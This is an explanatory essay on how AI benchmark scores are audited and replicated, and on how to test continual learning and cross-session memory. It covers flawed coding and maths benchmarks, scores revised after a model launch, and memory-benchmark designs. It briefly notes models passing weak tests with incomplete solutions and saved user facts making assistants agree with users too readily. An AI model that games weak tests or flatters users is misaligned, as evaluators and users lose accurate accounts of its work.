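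The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. Some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete solution, and in other cases the model may have guessed or known unstated requirements. CAIS's rerun of GPT-5.4 matched OpenAI's figures but used tasks with the same faults.

An individual programmer also audited the whole set and estimated, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. His figure is lower than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

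Epoch AI originally estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 in its FrontierMath benchmark contained an error. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, for a total of 42%. In Tier 4, the errors affected 19 of 50 problems. Unless the original sample was very small, chance can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%, so the earlier reviewers probably missed most of the errors or used a looser standard. The problems are hard to check because a typical one takes a specialist several hours.

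If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly fails every time anyone repeats the test. Astra's results give some reassurance about the corrected version, because a model working independently is unlikely to match 40 of 41 answers if many of them are wrong. The reassurance is weaker for the problems whose solutions OpenAI can see.

### The scores OpenAI changed after launch

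OpenAI published its Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it and put it back online later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed. The last column comes from OpenAI's page two days later.

| Model and test | First version | Changed to | On 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
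| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, new ExploitBench items | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Several of the changes made Astra look better, but by 5 September OpenAI had reversed all of those except the 0.2-point change in coding. The lasting changes to HealthBench, a medical test, favoured Anthropic. The final table is therefore not evidence that OpenAI inflated Astra's results. The process is harder to trust, because an outsider who tried to replicate the evening's figures would have been checking numbers that OpenAI soon abandoned.

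OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the saved version of the model, the harness and the run. Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% amounts to four problems out of 41, which is within the range of chance. The halved hallucination rate is impossible to assess because, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out, OpenAI's technical document on Astra doesn't give the number of test questions. A fall from about eight errors to four on 200 questions could easily be luck, but a fall from 210 to 100 on 5,000 questions could not.

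OpenAI gave conflicting reasons for the change in Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers can't buy, but on its page it attributes the 5.5% to a turn limit that customers using maximum effort don't face. An outsider wouldn't know which figure to reproduce.

A comparison can be unfair even when the figures are stable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI's table lists both scores in the same row, with a footnote about Astra's harness but none about Sol's. That row was unchanged on 10 September.

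Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes before a launch are common. He wants companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. A dated list of old values, new values and reasons would be enough.

### Obstacles to repeating a result

A company can update a model without changing its name. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September and a later version, labelled 1017, at 78.1% in October. Without that label, someone repeating the September test on the later version would have got a different score and not known why. The version a company tests may also differ from the one it releases. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published scores from an internal version of Llama 4, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results,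 according to Forlini.

If a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it unless its weights are public. Saved transcripts still let people rescore the model's answers if someone corrects the answer key, so they are worth keeping for as long as the claim matters.

Restricted access can prevent outsiders from repeating a result. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. The public version refuses to create working attacks, so a customer who repeated the test would mostly measure refusals. To replicate the result, an outside evaluator would need OpenAI to provide the unrestricted version and the right to publish. Customers can use Astra, but only ARC Prize can run it on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize says it can't verify the authenticity of self-reported scores on the public games. Several of those scores are close to 100%.

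At the prices ARC Prize reported, Astra's 12 semi-private runs cost about $359,000, and running each one five times would cost about $1.8 million. At that price, an evaluator may want the developer to pay, which is acceptable if the evaluator discloses the payment and receives it whatever the result. The evaluator could also repeat only the run on which the claim depends. Three more runs at high effort in the Provider Adapter harness would cost about $56,000 and show whether 99.9% is typical.

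## Testing learning without retraining

The tests described so far measure what a system can do within one task or game. People also get better at a new job over months. Continual learning means learning new skills from ongoing experience while keeping the old ones, without a new training run by the developer. ARC-AGI-3 tests a little of this, because players must use what they learn in one level of a game in the next. But a system can finish a level without learning the game. ARC Prize describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, and then got stuck on the second.

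### Three ways to improve after release

In-context learning is improvement that comes from material in the model's current input, without any change to its weights. Suppose an assistant queries a company's database, assumes prices are in dollars, and learns from an error that they are in cents. If that exchange is still in the context window when the next question arrives, the assistant can use cents from the start, but it loses the correction once the exchange drops out of the window.

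Software outside the model, called the harness, can preserve the lesson. After a task, the model writes a note and the harness saves it. Before the next task, the harness searches for the saved notes that best match the new task and adds them to the input. The model still learns in context, but the notes outlast the session. This also adds ways to fail, because the model may write down a wrong lesson, the search may return a misleading note, or the model may misapply a good one. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the saved skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill that was useful on one kind of task helped or harmed overall performance.

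A system can also update its weights during use:

1. It turns new experience into training examples.
2. It measures how far its current answers are from the right ones.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.
4. It keeps the new weights for later tasks.

The same weights also hold the model's old skills, so adjusting them for a new task can damage those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits rotated by 20 different angles. It reached 89% accuracy when trained on all the angles mixed together. When it learned one angle at a time, with five passes over each, its final average was 43%. Their remedy stores some examples of each earlier task and alters any update that would increase the error on them, which brought accuracy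 back to 89%. But it needs stored examples of every skill worth keeping, and nobody has a complete list of those skills for a model trained on much of the internet.

Test-time training, a newer approach, builds a training exercise from the material a model is given during use, then adjusts the weights or a trainable memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that this contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later interactions. In 2025, MIT researchers introduced self-adapting language models, which write their own training examples from new material. The researchers rewarded a model for examples that improved its results after the update, but found that it still lost earlier material as updates accumulated. Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, treats a model as a set of parts that update at different speeds, so that fast parts can take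 in new information while slow ones preserve older knowledge. Google demonstrated it on an experimental model.

All three mechanisms can look the same to a customer, who sees only that the assistant has stopped making a mistake. A test of continual learning should therefore measure the improvement regardless of how the system stores what it learned, and report the mechanism separately.

### Forward and backward transfer

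Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined two measures that are still in use. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a task the system has not yet practised. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on a task the system has already practised. To calculate them, a tester scores the system on every task after each stage of learning. The table shows invented scores for three tasks.

| Stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
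|---|---|---|---|
| Before any practice | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After learning task 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| After learning task 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| After learning task 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Let *R*ᵢ,ⱼ be the score on task *j* after learning task *i*, *b*ⱼ the score on task *j* before any practice, and *T* the number of tasks. Then

backward transfer = the average of *R*ₜ,ⱼ − *R*ⱼ,ⱼ over tasks 1 to *T* − 1, where *t* = *T*

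forward transfer = the average of *R*ⱼ₋₁,ⱼ − *b*ⱼ over tasks 2 to *T*

In the example, task 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and task 2 from 0.70 to 0.65, so backward transfer is (−0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.125. The system has lost an average of 12.5 points on what it had learned. Just before the system practised them, task 2 was 0.10 above its starting score and task 3 was 0.20 above, so forward transfer is 0.15. (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took *b* from an untrained network. For a commercial model, the natural baseline is the system as delivered.)

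A backward transfer of zero isn't necessarily a good result, because a system that learns nothing has nothing to forget. A gain on one task can also cancel out a loss on another. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts gains and losses separately. It calls only the gains "backward transfer", so its figure can't be negative and isn't comparable with the one above.

Yang and colleagues also show that forgetting can occur when the weights never change. They tested eight memory systems built around the same frozen model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and returned to one task every 6 to 12 tasks without letting the system learn from the retest. On coding tasks with mostly unhelpful experience between retests, HippoRAG-v2 had the best forward transfer, averaging 7 points above its starting score on the retested task. But its shortfalls from the level it had reached after a short warm-up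 averaged 16 points. Because the model was frozen, the notes it received must have caused these changes in score.

### A test with a memory-wiped control

A rising score over a series of tasks doesn't prove learning, since the later tasks may be easier. A high final score doesn't prove it either, because a strong model may have been able to do the tasks from the start. The remedy is a control arm, a second copy of the system that faces the same tasks but has its memory wiped before each one. The evidence of learning is the gain over this control. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express it as a share of the possible improvement:

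normalised gain = (score with memory − score when wiped) / (maximum score − score when wiped)

Suppose system A scores 88 out of 100 with its memory and 86 without, and system B scores 60 with and 40 without. A is more capable, but its normalised gain is only 2/14, or 14%, while B's is 20/60, or 33%.

A full test could go as follows:

1. Write a stream of about 40 related tasks that depend on facts nobody could know beforehand, such as the layout of an invented company's database. The system should start well below the maximum score and get feedback it can learn from.
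2. Run one copy through the stream with everything it retains. Before each task, wipe the control copy's conversation, notes, files and any changes to its weights. Keep the model version, tools and instructions the same for both.
3. Set the same limits on time and money for both copies, and count the cost of writing notes or updating weights towards them.
4. Run a third copy with notes from an unrelated stream, to check whether the content of the notes matters.
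5. After the stream, give all three copies unseen tasks that use the same hidden facts in a new way.
6. Retest old skills, using fresh versions of the early tasks and a sample of things the system could do before the stream began.
7. Put people through the same stream with the same feedback, tools and time. Nobody can wipe a person's memory, so the human control group consists of other people who start with the late tasks.
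8. Repeat the whole stream with fresh copies and in several different orders.

Yang and colleagues found that running the same tasks in two different orders changed the ranking of the agents they compared, so the order matters. Within each repeat, all systems should also start from the same conditions. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes three repeats in which all the methods had the same starting conditions and random seed.

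Suppose the copy with memory solves 26 of the 40 tasks and the wiped copy solves 18, a gain of 20 percentage points. The copy with memory might have solved 11 tasks that the wiped copy failed, and failed three that the wiped copy solved. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) recommends reporting these two counts separately, because overall accuracy hides the harm memory does. If memory made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about 6% of the time, so one stream of this size isn't quite enough to show that memory helped. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because one wrong note can cause several later failures. The tester should therefore repeat the whole stream and treat each run as a single observation.

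### What recent benchmarks have found

Continual Learning Bench comes closest to this design. It covers six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. The fewer exploratory queries the system uses, the higher its score. Halfway through, the database changes, and the system has to discard part of what it learned.

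The highest normalised gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history left in its input. The results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that this simple method outperforms dedicated memory systems. With Sonnet 4.6, the full history beat a notepad that the model maintained itself, by 25.4% to 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, a memory product called Mem0 matched the full history (20.2% to 20.1%), and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad was slightly ahead. The gain is also a poor measure of competence. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad improved a good deal on its wiped control but was only slightly better than GPT-5.4 with no memory.

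Domain experts confirmed that the tasks were realistic and learnable, but the evaluation compares AI systems only with each other, not with human learners. Each stream has tens of problems, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested newer models on machine-learning research. Each agent worked through streams of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task to build a model that makes predictions from data. One copy of the agent kept its session and files between tasks, while the other started each task afresh. The final result is the quality of the solution the agent submitted. The speed score is the quality of its best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. A solution worth 80 points earns about 53 if the agent finds it after 10 minutes and 27 if it takes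 20. The table shows the first copy's gain over the second on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Gain in speed score | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Memory made all five agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. On average, the copies with memory led by 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and by 1.2 points at the end. Much of the lead came from submitting a first working solution sooner. Kimi K3, for example, submitted its first about nine minutes earlier with memory. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of this head start and of the first solution's quality, no agent kept an advantage. The agents seem to have learned how to get started but not how to improve a solution.

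The time limit therefore affects the verdict. In a further experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on one family of tasks, experience improved the final result less as the limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour. A test may show a large benefit from experience under a very short limit and none under a long one, so it makes sense to report results for several limits.

Qin and colleagues also ran the check with unrelated notes, on a stream of energy forecasting tasks. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, notes from an unrelated stream improved the final result about as much as notes from the right one, so the improvement in these two models probably did not come from specific knowledge of the earlier tasks. The experiment was small, and most comparisons in the study come from a single pair of runs.

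Continual Learning Exam is larger and closer to office work. It has 120 tasks, each a series of five linked assignments in one professional role, and a system that fails an assignment forfeits the rest of the series. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise once after feedback. Because of the forfeits, this figure understates how often it passed the assignments it reached. A system with no ability to learn and a steady 80% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete about 54%.

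The 47.7% doesn't measure learning either, because the experiment has no control run with the memory wiped. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring learning would take a separate comparison. Its grading may also fail some good work. An AI grader checks an average of 27 items per assignment, all of which must pass, and it agreed with human judges on 96.9% of items. If its errors were random, it would judge all 27 items correctly only about 42% of the time. Opus 5 passed 79% of first assignments without a revision, so the errors can't be that damaging, but some failures may still be grading errors.

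An older benchmark, LifelongAgentBench from 2025, consists of tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) describes a protocol for this benchmark that lets a system reuse experience only from earlier tasks. Asawa and colleagues object that LifelongAgentBench is organised around well-known skills, such as using standard database commands. A strong model already has these skills from training, so it has little to learn.

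*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, tests something narrower. It gives a model a document containing new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country, and asks the model to apply it. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. In a check without the documents, the success rate was below 1%, which is good evidence that the answers weren't in the training data. But the model gets all the material at once, so the benchmark can't measure whether the model improves with experience.

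Several of these studies found that memory can make a system worse. On coding tasks, four of the eight memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than the same model without memory, whether the earlier tasks were mostly helpful or mostly unhelpful. AutoSkill, the best system on coding, did slightly worse than the model without memory on tasks that involved using tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model kept rewriting and condensing its notes. The notes helped at first, but with further rewriting they became worse than having none, which a short test could have missed.

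None of these results is for GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether it learns from experience.

### A test that forbids prior knowledge

*AGITB* (Šprogar, 2026) tests learning much more strictly. A system receives a stream of signals, each made up of ten zeros or ones, and must predict the next signal. It must start with no knowledge of its environment, so it can't be pretrained, as language models are on huge amounts of text. The benchmark has twelve requirements. For example, the system must predict unseen parts of a sequence better than chance, and every input must leave a permanent trace in the system. A system must pass each test 5,000 times, and failing any one test means failing the benchmark. Šprogar reports that no system evaluated so far has passed.

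A pretrained model such as Astra fails the first requirement however well it learns, and so does any adult human. Šprogar acknowledges that an adult brain is no longer a blank slate and suggests that only a brain at the earliest stage of development would qualify. He sets this rule because a system with built-in knowledge may be relying on its designers' interpretation of the signals instead of working out their meaning for itself.

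The claims about Astra compare a finished system with educated adults, whereas AGITB tests learning from nothing. An educated person can be good or bad at learning a new job, and so can a pretrained model, so a test of learning doesn't have to exclude prior training. AGITB is better suited to comparing learning methods before any pretraining. Failing it would refute a claim that a system has reached general intelligence only under a definition that requires learning from nothing, and most of the definitions discussed earlier do not. Passing wouldn't establish the claim either, since Šprogar says the benchmark doesn't assess reasoning or language.

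### Does general intelligence require lasting changes to the model?

Some researchers and commentators cite the lack of continual learning as a reason to deny that current systems have general intelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their own mistakes. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. He thinks no set of instructions would produce a good player. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel later that year that continual learning was one of several things current models lacked. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that intelligence is learning from the results of one's own actions, and that language models are the wrong starting point because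 they do not learn this way during use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested instead in an early 2026 interview with Patel that broad training combined with learning inside a long context might be enough for most of what people want from such systems. On this view, a model that already knows a great deal has less to learn on the job than a person does, and can pick up the rest by reading. Amodei also expected progress on continual learning itself.

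The size of the context window limits how much a system can learn by reading. A window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is a lot of material for one project, but it is little more than a working week of reading. A system that has been in a job for six months would have to condense its experience or search through it, and the memory systems described above often went wrong at that step.

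Part of this dispute is about how to define general intelligence, which no test can settle. The factual question is whether a system with fixed weights can keep improving at a job as people do.

If a system with fixed weights kept pace with human learners over a long stream of tasks, that would be evidence against the claim that lasting changes to the model are necessary. Suppose that after 200 tasks, people who have worked through the stream score 30 points higher than newcomers. If the system also scores 30 points higher than a control copy with its memory wiped, matches people on the transfer tasks and retains its old skills, then notes and context were enough for those tasks. A critic could still object that this isn't real learning, but would have to identify something the system failed to do.

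The opposite claim, that context and external memory are enough, would be less plausible if the system's gain levelled off at 10 points while people kept improving. That alone wouldn't refute the claim, because the memory software might be poor. The evidence against it would be much stronger if a second system kept improving with the same model, experience and budget, but with updates to its weights. Even then, someone could promise better memory software next year, so supporters of the claim should name the system they expect to succeed and the date by which they expect it to.

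The benchmark results so far are evidence against the claim that existing memory software is already enough, since the best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. They are not evidence that changing the weights would work better, because Asawa, Qin, Yang and their colleagues all kept the weights fixed, as did the experiments in *Continual Learning Exam*.

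## Testing memory across sessions

Getting better at a job depends on remembering what one has learned. A tester can check this directly by telling a system something new, ending the session, and asking about it a week later. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability in the ten-ability battery.

### Working memory, storage and retrieval

Three of the battery's ten abilities concern memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test working memory by giving a system the list 10, 20, 30 and asking it to append 40 and then reverse the list. They test long-term memory retrieval by asking it to list uses for a pencil in one minute, or to describe Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. The third ability, long-term memory storage, is the ability to keep new information for later.

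The battery uses films to test both working memory and storage. Questions asked right after the film test working memory, while those asked in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experience, test storage.

GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text but lost points on sound and images. It earned four points for retrieval fluency and none for retrieval accuracy. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual quiz.

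A system may answer wrongly after a delay because it stored the fact poorly or because it failed to retrieve it. A hint or a multiple-choice question helps the tester tell these apart, because a system that picks the right answer from a list more often than chance must have kept something. If the system saves its memories as readable text, the tester can also look for the fact there.

### The storage tasks

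The battery has nine storage tasks, worth ten points in all.

| Type | Task | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Linking sights, sounds and words | 2 | Name the speaker of a voice sample |
| Associative | Keeping to preferences and corrections | 1 | Use the Oxford comma without a reminder |
| Associative | Procedures | 1 | Apply a named cipher, or clean a dataset in three set steps |
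| Meaningful | Stories | 1 | Explain the plot and motives in a new 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | Films | 1 | Explain why a character acted as she did |
| Meaningful | Episodes | 1 | Say whether one topic came up before another |
| Verbatim | Short sequences | 1 | Reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a short proof |
| Verbatim | Sets | 1 | List 10 to 20 words |
| Verbatim | Designs | 1 | Redraw a labelled circuit diagram |

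Some of the corrections update facts that have changed. For example, a user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds, not 155, and a week later asks for her body mass index without repeating her weight.

Most of the examples specify a delay of "48 hours' worth of experiences", and a few specify a week's worth. For a model with fixed weights, the amount of experience matters more than the time elapsed. A context window of one million tokens holds about 50 hours of reading, more than anyone could do in two days, so a system could still pass after the delay by using only its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues prevent this by requiring a new session for the test.

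Some of the pass marks would be hard for people to reach. On the word list, a system must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be right. Few people could do that two days after seeing 20 words once. A tester who wants to compare a system with educated adults should give those adults the same tasks with the same delay.

### Why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero

Hiscott and Khoja, a co-author of the battery, explain that the models' weights stay frozen after training and that the models reset with every session. If nothing from the first session reaches the second, the model can only guess at what the user taught it. A much smarter model with the same setup would also score zero. Khoja and Hiscott considered storage the one gap that ordinary engineering would not close, though they expected closing it to take a single breakthrough rather than a new approach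 to AI.

Their explanation fits the models better than the products built on them, because many of those products keep notes between sessions. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that in many assistants the notes are short statements about the user, and that software puts all of them into the input of every later session. ChatGPT may save notes at each turn of a conversation, and Claude may do so at the end of a session.

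It is unclear whether the battery allows a product to save notes between sessions. Its rules require the tester to switch off external tools, such as internet search. If saved notes count as an external tool, every model with frozen weights will score zero. If they don't, a product could earn some of the points with very simple software, because a preference for the Oxford comma is easy to write down. It would have more trouble with things that are hard to put in a note, such as the sound of a stranger's voice.

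Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on a 2026 system, with or without its memory features. Fourati calculated scores for a model labelled "GPT-6?" with 30% for storage, but he made up that figure to illustrate his formula. Anyone judging Astra's memory therefore has to run the tasks.

### A test across sessions

Several published proposals cover parts of such a test. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) suggests giving the system facts over several days and testing its recall the next day and a week later. Reynolds proposes testing immediately after teaching and again after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days, each time in a clean session. The procedure below combines these ideas and adds a control.

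1. Invent about 200 facts about a fictional company and its staff, and two procedures with arbitrary steps. Divide them at random into two halves.
2. Open two separate accounts on the same system. Teach one half of the material to each account, so that each serves as the control for what the other learned.
3. Spread the teaching over several days of ordinary work, without announcing a test.
4. Test a random quarter of the facts immediately, then leave them out of the later tests, because answering a question is also a form of practice.
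5. In a later session, change some of the remaining facts.
6. End the session. Switch off web search, but leave on any memory feature that customers get, and record what it saves.
7. Give both accounts unrelated work. Vary the amount of work and the length of the delay separately.
8. Test in a fresh session, with different facts at each delay.
9. Put a group of people through the same programme.

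The final test should cover more than recall. Suppose the system learned that a colleague, Ines, is allergic to sesame, that deliveries moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and that the "Halden check" is a three-step way to verify an invoice.

| What the tester checks | Request | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "What is Ines allergic to?" | Sesame |
| Updating | "Which day should I keep free for the delivery?" | Thursday |
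| Procedure | "Run the Halden check on this invoice." | All three steps, in order |
| Use without a prompt | "Order snacks for my meeting with Ines." | Nothing with sesame |
| Refusal to invent | "What did I tell you about the Lyon office?" | That the user never mentioned one |

A system that always denies having heard something would pass the last check and fail the others, so the tester should report all five results. The last check also needs many questions, because a system that invents nothing in response to 20 questions could still have a true rate of invention as high as 14%.

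A system also fails when it uses a memory in the wrong place. *PersistBench* tests whether personal details leak into unrelated tasks and whether saved facts about users make the system agree with them too readily. A tester could ask for a letter of reference for Ines and check that it doesn't mention sesame.

Reynolds calculates retention by dividing the score after a delay by the score right after teaching. That can credit a system with remembering when it is only guessing. On questions with four possible answers, a system that has forgotten everything will still get about 25% right. The control account supplies the correction:

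share retained = (score after delay − control score) / (score right after teaching − control score)

His rule for choosing items, which excludes those with a "baseline accuracy" below 10% or above 95%, also needs changing. If that means accuracy before teaching, the rule removes every invented fact, because nobody could know it beforehand. If it means accuracy right after teaching, the rule removes everything the system learned perfectly. A tester can instead keep every item and report both the score right after teaching and the share retained.

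In the following invented results, the system scores 90% right after teaching, and the control account scores 10%.

| Unrelated material since teaching | Score after delay | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 86% | 95% |
| 500,000 tokens | 82% | 90% |
| 5 million tokens | 26% | 20% |

Each row tests 40 facts, so the scores have margins of error of roughly 11 to 14 points. The first two scores are too close to tell apart reliably, but the third is clearly lower. The sudden drop suggests that the software was putting old conversations back into a context window of about one million tokens and had run out of room. If the system relied on well-chosen notes, the scores would probably fall more gradually.

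The length of the delay can affect the results even when the weights are fixed, because some software condenses or deletes old notes on a schedule. If a system does worse after four weeks than after one day, with the same amount of unrelated work in between, such a schedule is the likely cause.

### What the memory benchmarks measure

Existing benchmarks cover much of this list, but most of them provide the history as text, and a model with a long enough context window can simply read it. LoCoMo, by Maharana and colleagues (2024), consists of invented conversations spanning up to 35 sessions. Some of its questions depend on one remark, and others on several remarks or on the order of events. LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. *MemMachine* (2026), a paper on a memory system, lists the five abilities these questions cover: extracting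 information, combining sessions, reasoning about time, tracking changed facts, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. EpBench tests memory for events in computer-generated stories. BEAM, from 2025, has 2,000 questions about much longer conversations.

| Benchmark | Length of the history | Share of a one-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | about 9,000 tokens on average | 1% |
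| LongMemEval | about 115,000 tokens | 12% |
| EpBench | 100,000 to 1 million tokens | 10% to 100% |
| BEAM | up to 10 million tokens | up to 1,000% |

A model with a window of this size can therefore take LoCoMo, LongMemEval and nearly all of EpBench without storing anything, as long as the tester supplies the whole history with each question. Only BEAM's longer conversations prevent this. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) concludes that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect short-term reasoning over the input, and that agents with these scores often fail to adapt over longer periods.

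LongMemEval reported in 2024 that commercial assistants and long-context models were about 30% less accurate when they had to find the facts in a long chat history. Companies have since replaced those models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. A high score today may only reflect larger context windows.

MemoryAgentBench, from 2025, presents material in pieces, which is closer to how people receive information. It tests whether a system can retrieve facts accurately, learn during the test, understand long material and handle conflicting facts. However, a long context window can also hold the pieces until it is full. HaluMem, also from 2025, checks separately whether a memory system extracts a fact correctly, updates it and uses it in an answer, so a tester can see where an error began.

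Newer benchmarks put more weight on changing facts and on action. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, in which a correct answer must combine information from several sessions and leave out facts that are no longer true. It compares six memory systems with models that read the full history. The memory systems all use GPT-4o mini to write their answers, so differences between them come from the memory software. But GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what a 2026 model could do with the same stored information.

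*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes MERIT, which scores an agent's actions rather than its answers. In its hard tier, the agent has to act on the latest value of a fact that has changed. This tests updating better than a direct question does, because an assistant may give a customer's new address when asked and still send the parcel to the old one. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, LongMemEval-V2 covers an agent's experience of websites, including workflows and recurring failures. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) puts facts and corrections in earlier chats about a construction project, and the agent has to combine them with a digital model of the building. Unlike the Hendrycks battery, it does not test learned procedures, which the paper leaves for later work.

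Some systems also keep memories in a form other than text. *RPMem* (2026) presents a method that stores what it learns about a user in numerical parameters and carries them from session to session. On a test of user preferences with five language models, the method scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than giving the model either no history or the full history, whichever did better. The researchers tested their own method, and remembering preferences is a small part of the battery. Still, the argument that a frozen model must score zero doesn't apply to a system like this.

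### Does an external store count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and document search "capability contortions", meaning uses of a strength to cover up a weakness. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to weeks of accumulated material. In their view, search retrieves facts from a database but doesn't replace a memory that integrates experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

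The best-known argument for the other side comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who doesn't have the disease, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as biological memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their reasons are that he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. They also consider a fourth condition, that he consciously accepted each entry at some point, but are less sure that it is necessary.

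A memory file that software loads at the start of every session meets the first three conditions at least as well as Otto's notebook. It is doubtful that the file meets the fourth if a separate program writes the notes.

The philosopher Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that human memory has detailed features that notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better if they came up with the words themselves, and old associations can interfere with new ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a notebook and a brain use the same kind of memory. It matters less here because Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence as matching what educated adults can do, and a system can do that without human weaknesses.

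An external store should count when the claim is about a product, the store comes with that product, and the system maintains the store without help. If the user has to say "remember this" or attach last week's file again, the user is doing part of the remembering. If the claim is about the model alone, the tester should switch the store off.

The practical complaints about external stores (cost, overload and scale) are predictions about what will happen as material accumulates. A test can check them by adding increasing amounts of unrelated work, so they are no reason to exclude external stores beforehand.

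To decide whether the store extends the system or substitutes for a missing ability, Reynolds proposes measuring performance with the full store, with 30% of its entries corrupted or missing, and with no store. If each step lowers performance by less than 20 percentage points, he counts the store as a genuine extension. If a step lowers it by more than 30, or performance collapses without the store, he counts the store as a substitute.

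This works for general knowledge, some of which the model also has in its weights, but not for newly taught facts. If a system keeps those facts only in its store, removing the store reduces recall to guessing, however well the system used them before. Inga would also forget the address if she lost the part of her brain that holds it. Even the partial damage is hard to interpret. If a system that recalls 80% of facts loses 30% of its entries, its recall would fall to 56%. That drop of 24 points lies between Reynolds's two limits.

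### Separating search from integrated memory

The remaining objection is that a memory store returns isolated facts, while a person's memories affect one another. A tester can look for this difference in the system's behaviour.

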